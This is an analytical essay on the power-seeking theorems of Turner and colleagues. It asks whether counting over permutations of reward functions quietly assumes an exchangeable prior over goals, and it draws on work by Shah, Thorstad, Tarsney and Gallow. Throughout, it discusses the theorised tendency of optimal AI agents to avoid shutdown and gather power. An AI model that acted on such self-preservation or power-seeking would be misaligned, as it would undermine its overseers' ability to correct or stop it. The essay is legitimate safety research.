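# Does counting over permutations of reward functions assume a prior over goals?

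## What an orbit comparison counts, and the objection to it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would often take the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring money, because those steps help with almost any goal. In writing on artificial intelligence, the thesis usually includes the more worrying claim that a capable system would resist shutdown and gather resources whatever its goal, since a system that is off or has no resources achieves very little. Steve Omohundro (in 2008) and Nick Bostrom (in 2014) argued for this informally. Sceptics such as Steven Pinker replied, also informally, that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate.

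Turner (2019) tried to formalize the thesis in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. The paper opens with a traveller who must reach a randomly selected point on Earth as quickly as possible, and who therefore probably begins by driving to the nearest airport. This depends on the destination being randomly selected, because a traveller whose destination is usually two streets away would usually have no reason to go to the airport.

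The theorems that grew out of this paper concern "most" goals, and people disagree about whether that word implicitly relies on a random selection of the same kind. Alexander Turner and his co-authors count the ways of rearranging a goal, and they think this avoids any particular assumption about which goals are likely. Critics reply that counting every rearrangement once is itself such an assumption.

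### A robot with three places to end up

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions open to an agent in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Consider a robot in an MDP with five states. It begins in Start, where going left takes it to Off, a shutdown state, and going right takes it to Hall. From Hall it moves on to either Workshop or Garden. Off, Workshop and Garden are final, meaning that the robot can never leave them.

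A reward function gives the robot a goal by assigning a number to every state, and the robot collects a state's number at each time step it spends there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as any policy can. Because the robot runs forever, we need a convention for measuring how much reward a policy collects. One convention multiplies reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. The other takes the average reward per step over the long run. Under average reward, the single steps the robot spends in Start and Hall don't affect the average, so only the final state matters. Left is then strictly better when Off has more reward than both Workshop and Garden, and right is strictly better when at least one of those two has more than Off.

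A permutation reshuffles which state gets which reward without changing the list of rewards. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to Off and 0 to the other four states. Shuffling can only move the 1, so there are five distinct results, which together make up the orbit of that reward function. Left is strictly better when the 1 is on Off, right is strictly better when it is on Workshop or Garden, and the two directions tie when it is on Start or Hall. So right is strictly better for two reward functions in the orbit, and left for one.

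If the five rewards are all different, say 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the orbit has 120 members. Off holds the largest of the three final rewards in a third of them, so 40 favour left and 80 favour right. (To "favour" an option means, here and below, to make it strictly better.)

### POWER, and why its ranking needs a prior

Turner's formal stand-in for power is a quantity written POWER, in capitals. It measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals the agent might have. The average requires a prior over goals: a probability distribution D that specifies how likely each reward function is. In lightly simplified notation, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the POWER of a state s as

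POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E( V(s) − R(s) )

where R is a reward function drawn from D, V(s) is the best discounted return obtainable from s under R, and E is the average over such draws. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer do anything about. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If the reward of each of the robot's states is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, Off has POWER 1/2, the mean of a single draw, because a robot in Off can only get Off's reward. Hall has POWER 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws. Start's POWER tends to 3/4, the mean of the largest of three draws, as γ approaches 1. States with more options ahead of them have higher POWER, which fits the everyday sense of "power".

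If the five states stay the same but the prior D puts all its probability on the reward function that gives 1 to Off and 0 to everything else, the best return from Off is 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the present reward leaves γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the formula's factor of (1 − γ)/γ gives a POWER of 1, the highest value possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The robot can never reach Off from Hall, so Hall has POWER 0. Start ties with Off at 1, because shutdown is one step away and the formula leaves out the current state's reward. No state is more powerful than the shutdown state under this prior, so the layout of the MDP does not settle the ranking on its own.

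The 2019 paper dealt with this by fixing the kind of prior in advance. Turner assumed that rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each state's reward is drawn separately from the same distribution. This is a sensible starting point because no state is special beforehand, so any difference between states has to come from the graph of what leads to what. But it is a strong assumption, and the conclusions can change even among IID distributions. In one of Turner's small environments, two routes are each optimal with probability 1/2 when state rewards are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. If the distribution instead favors high values, with a cumulative distribution of x² rather than x, the lower route is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, which is 53.75% at γ = 1/2. The environment then shows instrumental convergence, which it does not under the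 uniform distribution.

### From one prior to every orbit

Turner and colleagues introduced orbits to remove the IID assumption. They allow any prior D over reward functions and consider its orbit, which is the set of all distinct distributions produced by permuting the states. The orbit of a single reward function is defined the same way.

Their Definition 6.5 then says what "most" means. Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the prior: the probability that going right is optimal and the probability that going left is, for example, or the POWER of two states. The relation f₁ ≥ most f₂ holds over a class of distributions when, for every D in the class,

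|{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) > f₂(D′)}| ≥ |{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) < f₂(D′)}|

The vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. In every orbit, the number of members for which the first quantity is strictly greater than the second must be at least the number for which it is strictly less. Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote among the orbit's members that the first quantity cannot lose. The definition also covers individual goals, because a single reward function counts as a distribution with all its probability on that function.

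The word "most" suggests more than this. The comparison ignores ties, and there can be many of them. For example, a reward function might give 0 to one of the robot's states and 1 to the other four. Right is strictly better if the 0 falls on Off, and the two directions tie if it falls anywhere else. At least half of the orbit therefore makes right at least as good as left, but only one member in five makes it strictly better. The comparisons also hold only between pairs of states. If state B has at least as much POWER as A for most priors, and C has at least as much as B for most priors, the members of the orbit that form one majority need not be the members that form the other, so we can't infer how many members rank all three states in that order.

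Suppose an analyst is 70% confident that the robot's reward is 1 on Off and 0 elsewhere, and 30% confident that it is 1 on Workshop and 0 elsewhere. Left is then more likely than right to be optimal. Permuting this belief gives an orbit of 20 members, one for each way of assigning the 70% and the 30% to two different states. Right is more likely to be optimal in 12 of them, left is in 6, and 2 are ties. The definition is therefore satisfied, by 12 to 6, even though the analyst's own belief is one of the 6.

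Only one permutation is needed to prove that, in any orbit, at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left. Let φ swap Off and Workshop. If a reward function favours left, it gives Off more reward than either Workshop or Garden. Applying φ moves that larger reward to Workshop, so the new function favours right. Applying φ again restores the original, so two different left-favouring functions cannot become the same right-favouring one. Each left-favouring function is therefore paired with its own right-favouring function in the same orbit.

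The argument does not work in the other direction. A reward function that gives Garden the highest reward makes right optimal, and right stays optimal after φ is applied, because φ does not change Garden's reward. This extra outcome on the right is why there is no matching result for left. The general theorem requires the larger set of outcomes to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that some permutation maps the smaller set into the larger. The proof works the same way for priors as for single reward functions, since φ turns any prior under which left is more likely to be optimal into one under which right is.

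The older theorem is a special case. An IID prior treats all states alike, so permuting the states leaves the prior unchanged, and its orbit has only one member. A claim that holds "for most members of the orbit" is therefore an inequality about that prior alone.

Policies that are optimal for average reward tend not to end up in any given state that loops on itself, provided that the agent could settle in at least one other such state. Shutdown is usually a state that loops on itself, so these policies tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues apply this result to the video game Pac-Man with its scoring removed. In a position where going left means immediate death and going right keeps the game going, going right tends to be optimal because it lets the agent reach thousands of other states in which it could settle. They add that most of the reward functions in question look nothing like the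 game's real score.

Results about POWER and results about optimal action use the same counting, but one kind does not imply the other. In one small environment in the paper, with uniform IID rewards and γ = 1, the action that leads to more POWER is less likely to be optimal. It leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while the other action leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

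### The objection

Reading "at least half of the orbit" as "at least a 50% chance" turns the size of a set into a probability, which requires a rule for weighting the set's members. The rule that makes the two match is the counting measure, which gives every member of a finite set the same weight. The objection is that this rule is a uniform distribution. On this view, Turner and his co-authors no longer state an arbitrary prior as a hypothesis of the theorem, but they still assume one when they say "most".

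Turner and colleagues concede the central point in a footnote to Definition 6.5. They write that their talk of votes and of "most" implies that they have "endowed each orbit with the counting measure", and they allow that people may in practice be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. In their discussion section, they argue that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to make power-seeking optimal under the conditions of the theorems. But they add that there is prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

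No theorem in the paper proves that sentence about the absence of prior information. The sentence applies the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities one has no reason to distinguish should get equal probability. Someone can accept every proof in the paper and still reject this principle.

The same question came up on the forums where Turner presented the work. In a 2021 post, Turner described an agent that sees the world through a black-and-white webcam and flips one pixel at each step. One pixel "kills" the agent by ending its influence over what it sees. Turner wrote that picking one particular atom at random from the whole universe was about 10^117 times likelier than a utility function favouring the fatal pixel. A reader asked whether Turner was assuming a uniform distribution over utility functions in remarks like this, and whether the results would still hold under a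 more realistic one, such as a prior that prefers simple goals.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, replied that the theorems do not mention probability distributions. They typically state that for every reward function of one sort there are N of another sort. But Shah agreed that the comparison with atoms only makes sense given a uniform distribution, and that anyone who reads "tends to" as a claim about probability is using one. Turner answered that the results are not mainly about the uniform distribution. The result for that distribution follows from the one about orbits, and Turner had mentioned it to show how strong the tendency is.

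Turner is right that the orbit theorem is logically stronger than a claim about the uniform distribution. A majority in every orbit implies a majority under the uniform distribution, but a majority overall could include some orbits that go the other way. However, the reader had asked what happens when the goals within one orbit are not equally likely, and the theorem's greater strength does not help with that question. The theorem rules out an orbit in which left is ahead on the count, but a prior could still put most of its weight on the left-favouring members of every orbit.

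Turner also said that the early theorems covered a person maximally uncertain about the agent's goal, while the new ones cover most of the beliefs a person could have about it. This moves the difficulty up a level, because "most beliefs" means most rearrangements of a given belief, each counted once. The analyst above did not arrive at the 70% by picking one of 20 rearrangements at random. To turn "most beliefs" into a probability, someone would have to put a distribution on the space of distributions. A later forum post, *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power*, made a start on this. It proves that the event in question is measurable, meaning that it can be assigned a probability. It then tries two simple candidates for the distribution, but describes this second part as unfruitful.

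Shah and the reader were, in a sense, discussing different questions. One is whether the theorem depends on a prior over goals, and it does not. The count of 80 to 40 follows arithmetically from the MDP and the rule for permuting its states, so it is the same even for someone who is certain that the robot's reward is in the Off state.

Inferring from the theorem what an agent will probably do does require assuming a prior, because an orbit majority is only a count of goals, and a forecast also depends on how likely each goal is. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad discusses an inference of this kind, from power-seeking theorems to the likelihood that artificial intelligence will soon threaten humanity's existence. Whether weighting the goals equally is misleading, and by how much, depends on where the agent's reward function comes from. Exchangeable priors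 give every member of an orbit the same weight, though some are far from uniform over all goals, and under these priors the count correctly shows which option is more likely to be optimal.

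## Three outcomes and one choice: what equal counting assumes

In the forum post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner explains the orbit theorems with a choice that has the same structure as the robot's. An agent at Start can either take candy or wait and later choose between chocolate and a hug. All three outcomes are final. Candy corresponds to Off, and chocolate and the hug correspond to Workshop and Garden. Like the robot, the agent maximizes average reward, so only the final outcome counts. With only three outcomes, we can write out a whole orbit and see where an assumption about the agent's goal comes in.

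Suppose the three outcomes get the rewards 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are six orders:

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Strictly better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | waiting |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | waiting |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | waiting |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | waiting |

Candy is better for two members of the orbit, and waiting is better for four. The robot's count of 40 to 80 repeats the split in this table twenty times. There are twenty ways to assign two of the five rewards to Start and Hall, which never affect the robot's choice. For each of them, the possible arrangements of the remaining three rewards split 2 to 4.

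Turner gets the ratio without listing anything, using two swaps where the proof for the robot used one. Swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate turns any candy-favouring function into one that favours waiting, and so does swapping the rewards of candy and the hug. The two swaps never produce the same function, because the first puts the highest reward on chocolate and the second puts it on the hug. So every candy-favouring function has two waiting-favouring functions of its own, and waiting is optimal for at least two thirds of the orbit.

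With k outcomes to choose from after waiting, there are k such swaps, and the share rises to at least k/(k + 1). If candy's side also has several outcomes, what matters is how many separate copies of that side fit into the other. Turner's example has two fatal outcomes and 51 others. Only 25 copies of a pair fit into 51, so the theorem guarantees a share of 25/26, while Turner conjectured the slightly higher 51/53. For an environment as large as the real world, Turner concluded that nearly all members of an orbit would make survival optimal. (A note that Turner added in 2023 describes the post as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The reasons given there concern how training uses reward, not the counting.)

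A reader commented under the post that the argument seemed to work if each node is about equally likely to contain value. Turner replied that the post was about what the vast majority of variants of a goal make optimal, not which variants people are likely to specify. The reader's condition was roughly right, though, and can be stated exactly.

### The priors that have to agree with the count

Waiting has the orbit majority over candy if and only if, under every exchangeable prior, waiting is at least as likely as candy to be strictly better.

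To prove it from left to right, take any exchangeable prior and sort the reward functions into orbits. Each function belongs to exactly one orbit, and all the members of an orbit have the same probability. The probability that waiting is strictly better is therefore

P(waiting) = Σ P(O) × w(O)/|O|

where the sum runs over the orbits O, P(O) is the total probability of an orbit, |O| is the number of its members, and w(O) is the number of members that favour waiting. The formula for candy is the same, with the number of candy-favouring members, c(O), in place of w(O). An orbit majority means that w(O) is at least c(O) in every orbit. Each term in the sum for waiting is then at least as large as the matching term for candy, so the whole sum is as well. If rewards can take a continuous range of values, an integral over orbits replaces the sum and the reasoning stays the same.

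For the other direction, suppose waiting does not have the orbit majority. Then in some orbit, more members favour candy than favour waiting. A prior that divides all its probability equally among the members of that orbit is exchangeable, and under it candy is more likely than waiting to be strictly better. So if waiting is at least as likely as candy to be strictly better under every exchangeable prior, waiting must have the orbit majority.

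The closest published argument to this one is in *Natural Abstraction*, a 2023 forum post by paulom about agents that have to choose which information about their surroundings to keep. The post proves that if one choice can reproduce another's outcomes up to a relabelling, it does at least as well as the other under every symmetric distribution over utility functions. As here, a partial converse follows from the uniform distribution on a single orbit.

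The counting measure is the only weighting of an orbit's members that treats the outcomes symmetrically. Any two members of an orbit are permutations of each other, so a distribution that permutations leave unchanged must give them equal probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, each of the six members in the table gets 1/6. The same reasoning applies when rewards repeat. With rewards 2, 1 and 1, there are only three distinct members, each of which comes from two of the six permutations, so each gets 1/3. People can still reasonably dispute whether to treat the outcomes symmetrically at all.

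An exchangeable prior can be sampled in two steps: draw a list of rewards, then shuffle the list to assign the rewards to outcomes. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) gives this recipe for generating exchangeable data, and *Order statistics from exchangeable random variables are always sufficient* (2022) proves that the shuffle is the same for every exchangeable distribution. Exchangeable priors can therefore differ only in how they draw the list.

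Turner's theorem puts no condition on how the list is drawn. The agent might nearly always care about a single outcome, or it might care a little about everything, and the rewards can be tiny or enormous. The rewards also need not be independent. If the list is always 3, 2, 1 and we learn that candy has the 3, we know that chocolate does not, yet the prior is still exchangeable. But under an exchangeable prior, the values in the list can't affect which outcome is likely to get which reward. Such a prior can't include the belief, for instance, that agents who care strongly about one thing usually care about candy.

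In the candy example, the part of the prior that the theorem leaves open has no effect on the forecast. As long as two outcomes never tie for the highest reward, each of the three outcomes is equally likely to have it, so waiting is strictly better with probability exactly 2/3, whatever the list. This probability comes entirely from the shuffle, so every exchangeable prior without such ties gives the same forecast.

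The bare majority needs less symmetry than this. Waiting is at least as likely as candy if swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate leaves the prior unchanged, whatever the analyst believes about the hug. paulom's theorem covers partial symmetries of this kind. To guarantee the full two thirds, Turner's argument also uses the swap between candy and the hug. Anyone who accepts both swaps has accepted all six permutations, because every permutation of three things can be made by combining those two swaps.

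The same condition appears in an older debate about search algorithms. The "no free lunch" theorems cover search methods that try points one after another without repeating any. All such methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint proved that when some functions are more probable than others, the methods still perform equally well on average if and only if functions in the same orbit have equal probability. The probability can be divided between orbits in any way. They note that a distribution picked at random meets this condition with probability zero, and they conclude that one can't expect it to hold in realistic cases.

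That conclusion does not carry over directly to waiting and candy. Igel and Toussaint were looking for an exact tie between all methods, which the slightest asymmetry breaks. Turner's result is an inequality, which can hold despite some asymmetry. Exchangeability guarantees that waiting is at least as likely to be better, but so do many priors that are not exchangeable.

### A prior that leans towards candy

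Suppose the agent has one of three goals, each of which assigns a reward of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other two. An analyst who has watched similar agents gives the candy goal a probability of 0.6 and the chocolate and hug goals 0.2 each. Waiting is then optimal with probability 0.4. The theorem still holds, because candy is optimal for one member of the orbit and waiting is optimal for the other two.

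We can permute this belief too, as we did with the earlier analyst's 70% and 30%. With the outcomes in the order candy, chocolate, hug, the prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has three permutations: itself, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Waiting is optimal with probability 0.4 under the analyst's own prior and 0.8 under each of the other two. Two of the three therefore favour waiting, but again the analyst's own does not.

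*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) also presents "most" as a count of permuted versions of one's own credences. As before, the count bears on the agent only if the analyst's prior is like a random draw from its own permuted versions. That would make sense for someone who remembered that one outcome had a probability of 0.6 and the other two had 0.2 each, but had forgotten which outcome had 0.6.

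If the three relabellings are equally likely, the probability that the agent wants candy is the average of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which is 1/3, and the same goes for chocolate and the hug. Someone who counts the relabellings equally would therefore stop believing that the agent probably wants candy. Statisticians call this kind of averaging symmetrization. *Testing hypotheses generated by constraints* (2025) applies it to arbitrary distributions, and the result is always exchangeable. So counting equally over beliefs about goals, instead of over goals, still assumes an exchangeable prior. An analyst who trusts the evidence about candy has no reason to count this way, because doing so discards that evidence.

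Thorstad objects more generally that facts about permuted values are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has and not on permutations of them. Permutations would help predict behaviour if the agent could easily have ended up with any of them. An agent that favours shutdown would then be a lucky accident, and if people built many agents in much the same way, a good number would resist shutdown. But whether the agent could easily have had other values depends on the process that gave it its values, and Turner and colleagues' model contains no such process.

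### How lopsided a prior can be

Few real priors will be exactly exchangeable, so it matters how asymmetric a prior can be while the forecast still holds. We can measure asymmetry by comparing goals one at a time or by comparing whole distributions.

To compare goals one at a time, suppose that k permutations each turn every candy-favouring reward function into a waiting-favouring one, and that their results never overlap. Call the k results that come from a given function its partners. Suppose also that the prior never makes a candy-favouring function more than ρ times as likely as any of its partners. Each partner then has at least 1/ρ of the probability of the function it came from. There are k partners for every candy-favouring function, and no two functions share one, so adding everything up gives

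P(waiting) ≥ (k/ρ) × P(candy)

Therefore, once we set aside goals for which the two choices are equally good, waiting has at least k/(k + ρ) of the remaining probability. We have to set these ties aside because, as paulom notes, a symmetric prior can still put all its weight on an agent that is indifferent between everything.

With ρ = 1 the bound is Turner's k/(k + 1). Waiting has at least half of the untied probability as long as ρ is no larger than k. For the analyst who assigns candy a probability of 0.6, ρ is 0.6/0.2 = 3 and k is 2, so the bound is 2/5. Waiting has exactly that probability under this prior, so nobody could prove a better bound from k and ρ alone.

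The usual way to compare whole distributions is by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. "Waiting is strictly better" is an event, so if a prior lies within ε of some exchangeable prior, its probability that waiting is strictly better is at most ε lower than the exchangeable prior's. In the candy example without ties, that probability is therefore at least 2/3 − ε.

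Moving the prior a distance of 1/6, from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), is enough for waiting to lose its majority, since its probability drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Moving any further in the same direction puts candy ahead. The prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is 4/15 away from the uniform one, which again gives waiting a probability of 2/3 − 4/15 = 0.4.

The two measures give quite different impressions when there are many outcomes. Suppose an agent can choose from N final outcomes if it avoids shutdown, and has one of N + 1 goals, each of which rewards a single outcome. Suppose also that the prior gives equal probability to the N goals other than shutdown. The table shows what it takes for shutdown to be as likely as survival.

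| N | Share of the orbit that favours survival | How many times likelier the shutdown goal must be than each rival | Total probability the shutdown goal needs | Distance from the uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 2 | 1/2 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 10 | 1/2 | 0.409 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 1/2 | 0.499 |

The factor grows with N, which depends on how finely a modeller divides up the outcomes, while the total probability stays at one half and the distance never reaches one half. Judged by the factor, the forecast of survival looks very safe in a large environment, because overturning it would take an extraordinary bias towards one goal among a thousand. In terms of total probability, though, that bias is just the belief that the agent more likely than not wants to shut down.

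Which of these is the better guide depends on how the agent comes by its goal. If the process that produces the goal is unbiased or only mildly biased towards shutdown, the bias can't reach a factor of 1,000, and the count gives a good forecast. If the process aims at a particular goal and hits it six times in ten, that goal has a probability of 0.6 and the alternatives share the remaining 0.4, whether there are two of them or two million. Turner's comparison of the fatal pixel with one atom in the universe is therefore impressive for the first kind of process but almost uninformative for the second.

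Thorstad gives a human example in which a large count is weak evidence. A person who meets an old lady at a crossing can help her across or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Adding blackmail and murder, at −150 and −500, makes four values with 24 permutations, and 18 of these put the highest value on a crime. Listing more crimes would raise the proportion further, but it would hardly make this person more likely to commit one. The example is persuasive because we already know a lot about how people come to value helping over robbing. It shows that a count can be badly misleading, but not that it misleads in the case of artificial agents, because people disagree about how those agents come to value one outcome over another.

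### What holds without weights

One part of Turner's result doesn't need any weighting. If an orbit contains a reward function that favours candy, it also contains functions that favour waiting, and swapping two rewards turns the first into one of the others. This is true even if an analyst gives the candy goal a probability of 0.99.

A majority under a single uniform prior would guarantee less, since the exceptions could include entire orbits, such as all the goals whose rewards are small, or all the goals that reward only one outcome. An engineer who wanted an agent that takes the candy could then choose rewards from such an orbit and assign them to the outcomes in any order. The orbit theorem rules this out. Unless all the rewards are equal, the engineer has to assign the right reward to the right outcome.

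This is the best reason to count within orbits rather than over all goals at once, and it supports a practical worry. Turner and colleagues suggest that even designers who try to specify a good reward function may struggle to pick members of an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem shows that there is always a wrong member one swap away, but not how often designers' mistakes amount to such a swap. For example, if a designer confuses chocolate with a hug, waiting is optimal either way.

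A much older way to compare options uses no weights. It calls one option better than another only if it is at least as good under every goal. Waiting fails this test because candy is better under one of the three single-outcome goals. Waiting would pass if candy were still available later, because an agent that waited could then get anything it could have got by not waiting.

Such cases are rare. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines one kind of power by inclusion. Position A gives at least as much power as position B if the agent can achieve from A everything it can achieve from B. In that case, every goal ranks A at least as high as B. But Tarsney calls the requirement very demanding, because most choices give up some possibilities to keep others, and expects that a real-world agent will rarely, if ever, face options that meet it. For other purposes,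 the paper assumes outright that the distribution over utility functions is symmetric.

*Natural Abstraction* uses Blackwell's theorem to reach a similar result for information. Report A is at least as useful as report B for every possible goal if and only if someone with A could produce B by leaving things out or adding noise. A weather report that distinguishes rain, snow and dry weather is therefore at least as useful for every goal as one that distinguishes only wet from dry. But if one report distinguishes only wet from dry and another only warm from cold, neither is better for every goal. The same is true of any two different ways of sorting the possibilities into the same number of categories. Because requiring agreement across all goals leaves so many reports unranked, paulom turns to distributions over utility functions to get a finer comparison.

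Unanimous rankings do have an advantage over majorities, which is that we can chain them. If every goal ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then every goal ranks A at least as high as C. Majorities can go round in a circle. Suppose that three goals are equally likely, and that they score three options as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Goal 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
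| Goal 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A beats B under two of the goals, B beats C under two, and C beats A under two. paulom found that cycles like this can arise even when the distribution over utility functions is symmetric, and so ranked options instead by their average utility or by the probability that each is the best one available. Neither method can produce a cycle for any given prior, but both require a prior.

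## Randomly drawn utility functions: symmetry stated as an assumption

The philosophers Tarsney and Dmitri Gallow work in the opposite order from Turner and colleagues. They first write down a probability distribution over goals and then ask which choices it makes likely. Both intend their distributions to represent ignorance of what the agent wants, but they choose different ones.

### Tarsney's random agent

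Tarsney replaces the MDP with a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of final outcomes (at least three). A utility function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by each outcome's probability.

Tarsney calls a utility function "randomly generated" if it comes from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must be symmetric (equivalently, exchangeable). It must be regular, meaning that every region of non-zero volume in the space of utility functions has positive probability. And it must be "almost surely non-uniform", meaning that utility functions that value all outcomes equally have probability zero, because an agent with such a function has in effect no goals.

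A prior that gives equal probability to the candy, chocolate and hug goals, and none to any other goal, is symmetric but not regular. Ignorance of the agent's goals doesn't clearly justify assuming that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, or that they are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so Tarsney assumes neither.

A random agent maximizes the expected value of a randomly generated utility function and picks at random between options it values equally. Tarsney calls a way of ranking positions in decision trees, such as a definition of power, weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one. The ranking is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. These requirements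 must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

Each position gives an agent a set of achievable lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney compares these sets in four ways, starting with the inclusion relation from the previous section.

| Relation | Position A gives more power than B if | Convergence | Does the proof use symmetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
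| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | strict | no |
| Interiority | A also offers every small variation on each of B's lotteries | absolute | no |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after some relabelling of B's outcomes | weak only | yes |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after some relabelling of B's outcomes | strict | yes |

The first two results don't need symmetry. In the proof for inclusion, the agent can do anything from A that it could do from B, so it never strictly prefers B. Under some utility functions, one of A's extra lotteries is strictly better than every lottery in B, and regularity gives these functions a positive probability. The agent splits its choices evenly when A and B tie, so overall it chooses A more than half the time. For interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes can improve on its best lottery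 from B by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent can do nothing, which leaves it with a single lottery. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by sitting still, survival offers at least as much power, because the surviving agent's options include the destroyed agent's only one. This argument doesn't count permutations, but it depends on treating sitting still and being destroyed as the same thing.

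The relabelled relations are closer to Turner's theorems. For instance, waiting beats candy by permuted inclusion because of the swap between candy and chocolate. Tarsney also shows why permuted inclusion gives only weak convergence. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between lotteries with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). After swapping outcomes 1 and 2, down offers the same lottery as up, plus one more. But an agent always goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and always goes down if it has the opposite preference. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is equally likely to go up or down, and the extra lottery never changes which it does.

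### Why no ranking covers every choice

Tarsney proves that no score can rank every position by power so that a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the position with the higher score. The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With four outcomes, the proof works as follows.

In the first position, the agent can remove one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can boost one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Removing the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while boosting a good one gives it 5/6. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Boosting the good outcome gives it an expected utility of 1/2, while removing a bad one gives it 1/3.

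A symmetric distribution can put nearly all its probability on agents very close to the first kind, with a little spread over everything else to keep it regular. An agent drawn from it almost certainly chooses removal. Another symmetric and regular distribution makes boosting almost certain. A complete ranking must place removal at least as high as boosting, or the reverse, and in either case one of these two distributions contradicts it. So no complete ranking is even weakly convergent.

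Tarsney considers a score that averages, over all events, the highest probability an agent can give each event. In the four-outcome example, removal and boosting both score 31/48. They are therefore equally powerful by this measure, although a random agent may be almost certain to choose one over the other.

The agent can remove or boost any outcome it likes, so permuting its utilities changes which outcome it picks but not whether it removes or boosts. Throughout an orbit, the agent prefers removal exactly when the two middle utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest together. The forecast therefore depends entirely on the list of values, unlike in the candy example, where it came entirely from the shuffle and the values made no difference. Symmetry gives no information about which list to expect.

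Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to give better predictions about agents that have a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so every expected utility maximizer values it at least as highly as any other position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utilities only slightly. Tarsney thinks convergence may predict little when even the most powerful agents have no realistic chance of nearly absolute power, and seeking power is risky or means giving up a quiet life.

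The attraction of absolute power doesn't depend on symmetry either, because an agent that can get anything can get its favourite outcome, whichever that is. But how much risk an agent would take to get that power depends on its goals. Suppose an agent can settle for an outcome it values at u, or try for absolute power, succeeding with probability p and otherwise getting an outcome worth 0. If its favourite outcome is worth 1, it will try when p is greater than u. An agent that values the safe outcome at 0.9 needs better than a 90% chance of success, while one that values it at 0.1 needs only better than 10%. To forecast whether agents will try to gain power, we therefore need some idea of how satisfied they tend to be with what they already have.

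### Gallow's distribution and its three biases

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. The desires assign a number to each "world", a way that everything might turn out. Gallow calls them "sampled randomly" if our probabilities meet three main conditions. The expected value of every world is the same. Each world's value is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it. And the values are independent, so that learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about the others. (A technical condition also requires each world's value to have a continuous distribution.)

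Gallow's conditions are not the same as exchangeability. They allow us to be much more uncertain about one world's value than about another's, which exchangeability forbids. Conversely, an equal split between three single-outcome goals is exchangeable but not independent, because once we learn that Sia wants candy, we know that it doesn't want chocolate.

In the candy example, Gallow's conditions imply that candy beats chocolate with probability 1/2, so it beats both chocolate and the hug with probability at most 1/2. Gallow also proves that each of n options is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1/4 for three options. The probability that waiting is better is therefore between 1/2 and 3/4 under Gallow's conditions, while an exchangeable prior without ties makes it exactly 2/3.

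Gallow's second condition also implies that removing and boosting are each chosen with probability 1/2, because reflecting every value about the common average turns agents that are easy to please into agents that are hard to please and leaves the distribution unchanged. Tarsney doesn't rank the two choices because symmetry under permutation doesn't determine how common the two kinds of agent are.

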